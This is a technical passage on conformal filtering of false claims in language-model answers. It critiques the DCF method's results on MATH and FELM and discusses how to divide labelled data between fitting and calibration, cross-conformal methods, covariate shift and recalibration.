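| α | DCF coverage | Claims kept, DCF | Claims kept, frequency score | Claims kept, random blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 1.76 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| 0.04 | 95.6% | 2.22 | 1.14 | 1.71 |
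| 0.05 | 95.6% | 2.31 | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| 0.06 | 94.1% | 3.56 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.07 | 93.1% | 3.63 | 2.01 | 2.66 |
| 0.08 | 94.1% | 3.69 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| 0.09 | 90.6% | 5.57 | 2.75 | 3.63 |
| 0.10 | 89.6% | 5.99 | 3.33 | 4.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 141% is the increase from 0.73 to 1.76 claims kept at α = 0.03. Even after this increase, only about a quarter of each solution remains. At α = 0.01 and 0.02, DCF deleted every claim.

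Coverage met the target at α = 0.05 to 0.08 and missed it by less than half a percentage point at the other four levels. With 202 distinct problems, chance alone moves measured coverage by one to two points, so these results are not strong evidence either way.

The frequency score was a very weak baseline. Random blanking at the frequency score's coverage would have kept more claims at every level, for example 1.13 instead of 0.73 at α = 0.03. Comparing DCF with random blanking is a fairer measure of what DCF learned, and DCF kept 30% to 62% more claims across all levels. The frequency baseline was also unstable, keeping 3.33 claims at α = 0.10 in this comparison but 2.21 in a separate test of single features.

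On FELM, the frequency score was much more useful, and DCF's advantage was smaller. DCF kept 17.9% of claims at α = 0.01, compared with 11.1%, and 71.2% at α = 0.10, compared with 68.9%. Its coverage met the target at every level except 0.02, where it was 97.75%.

The frequency score kept more at three levels:

| α | Retention, DCF | Retention, frequency score | DCF coverage above target |
|---|---|---|---|
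| 0.06 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 0.9 points |
| 0.07 | 49.6% | 55.0% | 1.2 points |
| 0.08 | 52.7% | 61.3% | 1.6 points |

DCF's higher coverage may explain part of these losses. The smaller feature set may also have contributed to the loss at α = 0.08, since DCF's retention jumped to 69.0% at α = 0.09, where Hittesdorf and colleagues switched from 7 features to 20.

### Truth or the shape of an answer?

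One MATH solution with 12 correct claims shows why other signals can help. It uses Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. GPT-5-mini rarely used them when it solved the problem again, so several key steps got a frequency score of zero. At α = 0.06, the frequency score kept none of the 12 claims and DCF kept nine.

The eighth claim had a frequency of zero, but its trained score was 2.66. Reachability, a measure of how a claim connects to others in the graph, contributed 0.82, and the claim's position in the solution contributed 0.78. These two and three other measures of its links made up about 80% of the score. GPT-5-mini's judgements of the claim's relevance, coherence and use of the problem's data added only 0.31. A false claim in the same place with the same links would have scored at least 2.3.

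Agreement across samples had little effect, since support from all five resampled answers would have added 0.11, about as much as moving the claim one place later in the solution. In this example, DCF mostly replaced one signal with others, although Hittesdorf and colleagues describe it as combining complementary signals.

In their opposite example, a false claim appeared in all five new answers. The frequency score kept it along with the other six claims in the solution, while DCF deleted all seven. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to the claim's isolated position in the graph. That explanation is doubtful because the listed features mark the claim as a node with no incoming links but also give it one.

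On MATH at α = 0.03, the discrete coherent filter kept 1.60 claims using reachability alone. DCF kept 1.76, with coverage about one percentage point lower. Most of DCF's reported gain at that level therefore didn't require a learned combination of features. At α = 0.10, reachability alone kept 4.18 claims and DCF kept 5.99, so the other features and the training contributed much more.

Such features can be legitimate evidence if mistaken solutions really are structured differently. But Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their handling of wholly wrong solutions affected reachability on MATH, and that the score may not transfer to reasoning that is well structured but wrong. If annotators changed the links of solutions they had judged wrong, the feature would carry some label information into the score, and that information would not be available to a deployed filter. The FELM results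 fit this concern. At α = 0.10, reachability kept 1.29 claims there, only slightly more than the 1.06 that random blanking would keep, while the frequency score kept 2.80.

A fluent model can also produce a false derivation with the same number of steps and the same links as a correct one. Coverage could fall without any change in the graph features if such answers became more common after calibration, for example because the filtered model's style improved faster than its accuracy.

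### Did probability estimation fail?

Hittesdorf and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a widely used method for building ensembles of decision trees, on the same features to classify claims as accurately as possible. When the coherent filter used XGBoost's scores, it kept almost nothing at strict error levels. They conclude that a standard classifier can't replace training through the conformal procedure.

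The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The true probability of correctness is the best score for ranking independent claims, so a good enough estimate of it shouldn't do worse than a structural shortcut merely because it is optimized for accuracy. XGBoost may have estimated the probabilities badly. The paper's appendix lists the chosen settings for DCF at every level, but it gives no settings for XGBoost and no table of its results, so readers can't tell how well the trees predicted the labels or how much they were tuned.

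On MATH, the trees had little to learn from, since only about 27 of the 141 training solutions contained an error. With 30 features, trees can easily find groups that happen to contain only true claims and give them the highest scores. A false claim in a new solution can then fall into one of those groups and get a high score too.

Such mistakes do more harm when the allowed error rate α is low. With 141 calibration solutions and α = 0.03, four solutions with a false claim at the top of the scale are enough for the filter to delete every claim, including the true claims tied with the false ones. At α = 0.10, it would take 14 such solutions.

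A shortage of problems with errors is a less convincing explanation for FELM, which had about 267 of them. The published charts cover both data sets. If XGBoost collapsed just as completely on FELM, ties or poor settings are more likely causes.

Training through the graph has an advantage over training a classifier on single claims, because DCF's loss accounts for how mistakes accumulate across steps. If each true step has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold by mistake, and these mistakes are independent, a true claim with six true ancestors is kept about 70% of the time. The comparison with XGBoost doesn't isolate this advantage because it changed both the model and the objective. An experiment could isolate it by training the same logistic regression on the same features, once with log loss and once with DCF.

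DCF's scores show that its objective has little to do with separating true claims from false ones overall. At α = 0.09, false claims scored slightly higher on average than true ones, yet DCF kept twice as many claims as the frequency score. Hittesdorf and colleagues explain that only the claims near the threshold matter. They may be right, because a 91% target allows almost half of the solutions with errors to keep a false claim. But the gap between the average scores of true and false claims also fell from 0.45 standard deviations at α = 0.05 to 0.06 at α = 0.06, then rose to 0.54 at α = 0.07. These swings suggest that training found different patterns in the same few errors.

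Conformal training without the graph also failed. Hittesdorf and colleagues applied Cherian and colleagues' boosting to the same features, treating claims as independent. The boosted score kept fewer claims than the untrained frequency score in an ordinary filter. They read this as evidence that learning helps only when it includes the graph. But boosting had clearly raised retention on medical questions, where Cherian and colleagues had thousands of responses. The reversal could be due to a small training set, or to training the score for a filter that ignores links between claims when the test requires coherence.

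Classifiers trained for accuracy have worked in a related setting. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a whole set of connected steps contained a falsehood. Their filter adds steps one at a time and stops when the set's risk exceeds a calibrated threshold. A penalty for each added step is meant to ensure that the risk only rises, so the filter never has to re-evaluate a step it has passed.

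They tested three kinds of classifier on question answering at α = 0.1:

| Classifier | Coverage | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 91.1% | 16.5% |
| Support vector machine | 89.3% | 18.7% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 25.3% |

Like XGBoost, a random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, so neither using trees nor training for accuracy necessarily produces a blank answer. But the random forest was tested at a more lenient error level than 0.03, and it evaluated sets of steps instead of single claims, so its result doesn't directly contradict the XGBoost result.

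Training didn't always help, either. On MATH at the same level, Wang and colleagues' neural network kept 34.8% of claims with 90.8% coverage, while an untrained rule that used the highest risk of any step in the set kept 35.7% with 94.2% coverage.

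## How should labelled data be divided between fitting and calibration?

A trained score needs labelled responses both to fit its weights and to set the threshold. The conformal guarantee requires separate responses for each, so using more for fitting leaves fewer for calibration. The best division depends mainly on how many weights the score has and how many groups of prompts the guarantee must cover.

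### Why calibration needs fresh responses

In the first worked example, the highest-scoring false claims in nine responses had scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.85. Suppose the designer uses the same nine responses to improve the score. The two false claims with the highest scores happen to mention a year, and the other seven don't, so training subtracts 0.40 from the score of every claim that mentions one. Those two scores drop to 0.45 and 0.50, and the eighth value is now 0.55.

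If mentioning a year is unrelated to whether a claim is true, this improvement is due to chance. Suppose each new response contains one false claim, its original score is equally likely to be any of the nine values, and one claim in five mentions a year. The false claim passes the new threshold if its original score was 0.60, 0.85 or 0.90 and it doesn't mention a year, which happens 3/9 × 0.8 = 27% of the time. Coverage is therefore 73%, below the 80% target. This shortfall isn't visible in the nine reused responses because only one of them has a false claim above 0.55.

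The proof of the guarantee fails for the same reason. It requires the new response's conformity score to be equally likely to have any rank among those of the calibration responses, but training has lowered the scores of the false claims in its own data and not of those in the new response. Any decision based on the labels can have this effect, including which features to use and when to stop training.

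Using the same data for fitting and calibration becomes riskier as the number of weights grows. A linear score with d weights can be fitted to give any d claims arbitrary scores, as long as their features are linearly independent. With four weights, training can therefore push down the scores of about four high-scoring false claims, which hardly matters among thousands of responses. In Hittesdorf and colleagues' experiment on MATH problems, the score had 30 features and only about 27 training solutions contained an error. In principle, training could have given the highest-scoring false claim in each of those solutions an arbitrarily low score. A threshold calculated from them could then be far too low for new solutions.

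### What a small calibration set costs

A finite threshold requires the rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ to be at most n, the number of calibration responses, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. The minimum is 9 responses at α = 0.1, 19 at α = 0.05 and 99 at α = 0.01.

Rounding can also make the filter too strict when the calibration set is small. At α = 0.1, both 18 and 19 calibration responses give a rank of 18. Average coverage is 18/20 = 90% with 19 responses but 18/19 = 94.7% with 18, so with 18 the filter deletes more claims than it has to.

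A larger cost is the variation in coverage between calibration sets, since a deployed filter uses only one. If the scores have no ties and every response gets the same threshold, the coverage from one set follows a beta distribution. Its mean is close to 1−α and its standard deviation is about

√(α(1−α)/(n+2)).

With 100 calibration responses and α = 0.1, the filter's true coverage has a 5.5% chance of being below 85%. With 500, the chance is under 0.1%. A designer who wants to be 95% sure that the filter in use has at least 90% coverage can choose a higher rank for the threshold, which raises average coverage but deletes more claims.

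| Calibration responses | Standard deviation of coverage at α = 0.1 | Average coverage needed to be 95% sure of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 95.0% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 92.2% |
| 2,354 | 0.6 points | 91.0% |

Retention varies too, especially at strict error levels. With 300 responses and α = 0.01, the rank is 298, so the third-highest of the 300 conformity scores sets the threshold. A few labelling mistakes among high-scoring claims could determine how much the filter keeps.

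### Groups and features divide the budget

When each group of prompts has its own threshold, the formula applies to each group separately. Noh and colleagues note that small groups still get valid coverage but have more conservative thresholds and lower retention.

Splitting calibration data into groups quickly reduces the number of responses available for each. In one experiment on biographies, Cherian and colleagues calibrated on 5,338 responses and included an indicator for each of five bands of page views. The table gives each group's estimated size, based on its share of the data, and treats each group as if it had its own threshold.

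| Page views in January 2023 | Share of data | Calibration responses | Standard deviation of coverage at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000,000 | 8.7% | 464 | 1.4 points |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | 30.9% | 1,649 | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 to 99,999 | 39.5% | 2,109 | 0.7 points |
| 100 to 999 | 19.3% | 1,030 | 0.9 points |
| Under 100 | 1.5% | 80 | 3.3 points |

With 500 calibration responses in total, the smallest group would have seven or eight, too few for a finite threshold at α = 0.1. Collecting 100 for that group by random sampling would require labelling nearly 6,700 responses.

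A designer who knows the groups in advance can instead label 100 responses from each, 500 in total. This is valid when each group has its own threshold, because the guarantee then requires only that responses within a group be exchangeable. If every group reaches 90% coverage, overall coverage does too, whatever the mix of groups.

The medical questions also include a small group, the 100 from LiveQA, which is one of the benchmark's four collections. A typical split would put about 55 of these in the calibration set and 12 in the test set. Coverage for LiveQA would therefore vary by about four points between calibration sets, even though the full dataset has 2,354 responses.

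Other features also increase the amount of calibration data needed. With n calibration responses and a threshold that is a weighted sum of d features, average coverage without randomisation can exceed the target by up to about d/(n+1). For nine features, that is 0.4 percentage points with 2,354 responses and 3.0 percentage points with 300.

### What too little fitting data costs

Too little fitting data reduces retention but doesn't affect the guarantee. The amount needed depends on the number of weights in the score and, above all, on the number of errors available to learn from.

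A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight. Here the rarer outcome is usually a false claim. Claims in the same response are often wrong together, so it is safer to count responses that contain a false claim than to count false claims. Four signals then require about 40 such responses, and thirty features require about 300. If a third of responses contain a false claim, the designer has to label about 120 responses for four signals and 900 for thirty features.

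These numbers are only a rough guide. Early stopping or a penalty on large weights can make a score with many features usable on less data. Conformal training may need more data, because it splits the fitting data again at every step and its gradient depends on only a few false claims.

On MATH, Hittesdorf and colleagues had fewer than one training solution containing an error for each feature. On FELM, their other data set, a 70% training share would contain about 187 responses with errors, or about 27 per feature for the seven-feature set and nine for the twenty-feature set. They used logistic regression partly to avoid overfitting, but they didn't penalize large weights, so early stopping was the main protection.

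Even one adjustable number was hard to set on the MATH problems. The hand-made baseline score has a mixing weight, which controls how much a claim's score depends on the claims that follow from it. Hittesdorf and colleagues tried 11 weights from 0 to 1 at each error level. They report two such searches for the same frequency score, which gave the same weight at only one of eight error levels and gave 0 and 1 at α = 0.05.

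The mixing weight may have little effect on retention, which would make the disagreement over its best value harmless. But at α = 0.10, where the chosen weights were 0.8 and 0.9, the baseline kept about 50% more claims in one comparison than in the other. This gap suggests that the choice of split, or some other difference between the two runs, affected the results more than the mixing weight did.

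### How published experiments divided their data

The experiments differ widely in how much labelled data they set aside for calibration. The counts for Hittesdorf and colleagues are their stated percentages multiplied by the number of problems.

| Experiment | What the method fitted | Fitting | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and colleagues, medical questions | Four weights and the level function | 1,421 | 2,354 | 500 |
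| Cherian and colleagues, biographies | Three weights and the level function | 847 | 5,338 | 500 |
| Noh and colleagues, each data set | Weights for three verifiers | 1,500 for fitting and calibration together | Included in the 1,500 | 500 |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | A small network that adapts the cutoff | 720 | 960 | 720 |
| Hittesdorf and colleagues, MATH | Weights for 30 features | 141, plus 30 for early stopping | Not specified | 30 |
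| Hittesdorf and colleagues, FELM | Weights for 7 or 20 features | 497, plus 106 for early stopping | Not specified | 107 |

Before training, Cherian and colleagues set aside most of their responses for calibration. This split suits a score with only three or four weights and a threshold with several features. It also helps the level-adaptive method, which needs enough calibration data to make the stated level accurate in each interval.

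Within the fitting set, they used the same 1,421 medical responses to train the claim score and estimate the level function. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because neither step uses the calibration set. But a trained score tends to do slightly better on the responses it was trained on, so the estimated level may be a little too strict to reach the retention target on new ones. The score has only four weights, so the effect is probably small.

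Neither Cherian and colleagues nor Hittesdorf and colleagues report an experiment that varies the division while keeping the total fixed. Cherian and colleagues used several different splits, but other parts of the method changed too. A designer could easily run the comparison by fixing the total at 1,000 responses, varying the share used for fitting and calibration, and measuring retention and the variation in coverage at each split.

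### Which problems set DCF's threshold?

Hittesdorf and colleagues' method, DCF, switches back to the ordinary discrete filter after training, and that filter needs a calibrated threshold. They divide the problems into training, early-stopping and test sets, and their training algorithm ends once the score is trained. They don't state in either the data split or the algorithm which problems they used to set the final threshold, so a reader cannot confirm that they kept those problems out of training and early stopping.

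The MATH threshold probably didn't come from the early-stopping set alone. That set would contain about 30 problems, and a finite threshold at α = 0.03 needs at least 33, but DCF still kept some claims at that level. The final code may have produced a finite threshold by capping the rank at the highest available score, but the coverage proof would then not apply at α = 0.03.

The coverage figures also suggest that the actual split differed from 70/15/15. Twenty test sets of 30 problems would give average coverage in steps of 0.17 percentage points, but none of DCF's eight reported MATH coverages falls on a step. All eight match ordinary 20-fold cross-validation, in which each of the 202 problems is tested once, in sets of 10 or 11. For example, the 96.55% reported at α = 0.03 is the average coverage when there are six failures in sets of 10 and one in a set of 11.

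That would leave about 192 problems in each round for training, early stopping and calibration. DCF deleted everything at α = 0.02 but not at 0.03. This is consistent with a calibration set of 33 to 48 problems, but also with a larger set in which a few false claims had very high scores, so it isn't enough to determine the set's size.

The effect depends on which problems DCF reused, if any. Setting the threshold on the early-stopping problems would be mild reuse, since they only decided which version of the weights to keep. Reusing the training problems would be much more serious with 30 features. DCF's coverage was close to its targets, which is some evidence against severe overfitting, but 202 problems are too few to rule out a shortfall of a few points.

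### A plan for 1,000 labelled responses

Suppose a designer has 1,000 labelled responses, a third of which contain a false claim, and α is 0.1. The filter uses one threshold for every prompt. The table gives a reasonable starting split for a score with four signals and for one with thirty features.

| | Four signals | Thirty features |
|---|---|---|
| Responses for fitting | 200 | 550 |
| Responses for calibration | 600 | 300 |
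| Responses for testing | 200 | 150 |
| Fitting responses with a false claim, per weight | 17 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of coverage | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |

With four signals, 200 responses should be enough to find reasonable weights, and further labels are more useful for calibration. If equal weights are good enough, the designer can add those 200 responses to the calibration set.

The thirty-feature score is harder to accommodate because fitting it with ten error-containing responses per weight would take 900 of the 1,000 responses, leaving almost nothing for calibration or testing. The plan therefore uses six per weight, with a penalty to keep the weights small. Cutting the list to ten features before looking at the labels would raise the number to 18 per weight. If the designer instead chooses features by their correlation with the labels, they should use only the fitting set to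 do so.

The designer uses the test set to measure retention and find mistakes in the code, but the guarantee doesn't require one. If the designer has already committed to deploying the filter, they can add the test responses to the calibration set after testing, because those responses had no influence on the score. This would give 800 responses for calibration with four signals and 450 with thirty features, and reduce the standard deviations to 1.1 and 1.4 points.

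Stricter error levels and extra groups require more calibration data. With five equally common groups, 600 calibration responses provide 120 per group and 300 provide 60. At α = 0.01, a finite threshold requires at least 99 responses per group, so 120 is just enough and 60 is too few. The thirty-feature score is then a poor choice unless the designer can label more data or give up some of the groups.

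### Rotating the fitting and calibration sets

Cross-conformal prediction uses every response for both fitting and calibration, but never calibrates a claim score on responses used to fit it. With five folds of 200 responses, the designer trains five claim scores, each on 800 responses, and uses each one to calculate conformity scores for the 200 responses left out of its training.

For each of the 1,000 labelled responses, the filter scores the new claim with the version of the scorer that was not trained on that response. It then checks whether the claim scores higher than the response's highest-scoring false claim. At α = 0.1, the filter keeps the claim if this is true for at least ⌈0.9 × 1,001⌉ = 901 responses.

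The price is a weaker guarantee. Within one fold, the 200 held-out responses and the new response are all unseen by the score, so the usual argument about ranks applies. But the five folds share most of their training data, and averaging evidence from tests that depend on each other can double the probability of error. With K folds, coverage is at least

1 − 2α − 2(K−1)/(n+K).

With five folds and 1,000 responses, the guaranteed coverage is 79.2% at α = 0.1. Running the method at α = 0.046 raises the guarantee to 90%. The guarantee multiplies α by two to allow for the worst case, but coverage is usually close to 1−α when the five scores are similar.

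CV+ uses the same kind of comparison to build prediction intervals, and for a yes-or-no decision about a claim it gives essentially the same rule. Jackknife+ is CV+ with one response per fold. Its guarantee is 1−2α without the extra term, but it requires training 1,000 scores.

For a weighted sum of signals, using five folds adds little computation to filtering, because the system computes the compute-heavy signals once per claim and then applies five sets of weights. The method is most useful for scores with many features, where setting aside several hundred responses would noticeably weaken the fit. With four signals, an ordinary split leaves enough data for both fitting and calibration and has the stronger guarantee.

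### Choosing among several finished scores

A designer may also have several fixed scores and want the one that keeps the most claims. Calibrating them all on the same responses and then picking that one reuses the responses for selection, so the chosen score may have an unusually low threshold by luck.

The possible loss grows slowly with the number of candidates, M. A standard bound on the difference between observed and true frequencies limits the average loss of coverage to roughly

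√(log(2M)/(2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm, plus a smaller term. With 11 candidates and 500 responses, the two terms come to about 6.5 percentage points, so a filter with a 90% target still has at least 83.5% coverage. The loss is usually much smaller when the candidates are similar, as with 11 values of one mixing weight.

The designer can restore the full 90% guarantee by splitting the 500 calibration responses, choosing a score on 250 and calibrating it on the other 250. Coverage then varies by 1.9 points between calibration sets, compared with 1.3 points if all 500 were used for calibration.

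A method can also keep the guarantee without another split by including the new response when selecting the score. The labels of that response's claims are unknown, so the method tries every possible labelling. For each one, it selects a score by treating all n+1 responses alike, and rejects the labelling if the new response's conformity score ranks too high among the n+1. The filter keeps only claims that are true in every remaining labelling.

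The correct labelling remains with probability at least 1−α, and when it does, the filter keeps no false claims. The drawback is the amount of computation, because a response with ten claims has 1,024 possible labellings. For most filters, a separate selection set is simpler.

### When the prompts change

All these methods assume that new responses resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a filter with a single threshold has 95% coverage on prompts about well-known people and 70% on prompts about obscure people. If 80% of prompts are about well-known people, overall coverage is 90%. If users start asking about both groups equally often, coverage drops to 82.5%, even though the model and the filter are unchanged.

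This is a covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs occur. It multiplies the frequency of each group by a factor f, which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for well-known people and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for obscure people. A conditional threshold whose function class contains an indicator for each group keeps its 90% coverage without adjustment, even if the designer doesn't know the new proportions.

A filter with a single threshold can correct for the shift by giving each calibration response a weight of f(X), known as the density ratio, and using a weighted quantile. The new response also gets its own weight. This makes the calibration data less informative, because a few responses count for much more than the rest. If 80 calibration responses have a weight of 0.625 and 20 have a weight of 2.5, their effective sample size is

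(Σw)²/Σw² = 100²/156.25 = 64.

The weighted set of 100 is therefore about as informative as 64 unweighted responses. If the ratio is unknown, the designer can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, which requires no truth labels. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Neither approach helps if the model starts making more mistakes on the same kinds of prompts. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that user behaviour may also change in ways their function class does not include.

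### What to refit and what to recalibrate

Because truth labels are attached to claims rather than scores, a designer can respond to a verifier update by rescoring the stored calibration claims and calculating a new threshold, with no new labelling. Replacing the model that writes the answers takes more work, because the old labels describe claims that the new model may never make.

| What changed | New labels needed | Claim score | Threshold |
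|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of prompts, within the function class | None | Keep | Keep |
| The kinds of prompts, outside the function class | New responses | Keep at first | Recalibrate |
| The model that writes the answers | New responses | Keep at first | Recalibrate |
| A verifier or another base signal | None | Recompute the signals and refit if necessary | Recalibrate |
| The way the system extracts claims | The newly extracted claims | Recompute the signals and refit if necessary | Recalibrate |

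Recalibration comes first because it restores the guarantee even if the old score is no longer very good. 100 new responses are enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.1, although coverage would vary by about three percentage points between sets of that size. Refitting is worthwhile if retention is then too low. Old calibration responses can help with refitting, because the guarantee holds even if the fitting data doesn't exactly match current use.

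Regular checks can show when recalibration is needed. If coverage is still 90%, a random sample of 100 recent filtered responses should contain about ten with a false claim, and the chance of finding 20 or more is only about 0.2%. If coverage has fallen to 80%, that chance rises to a little over half.
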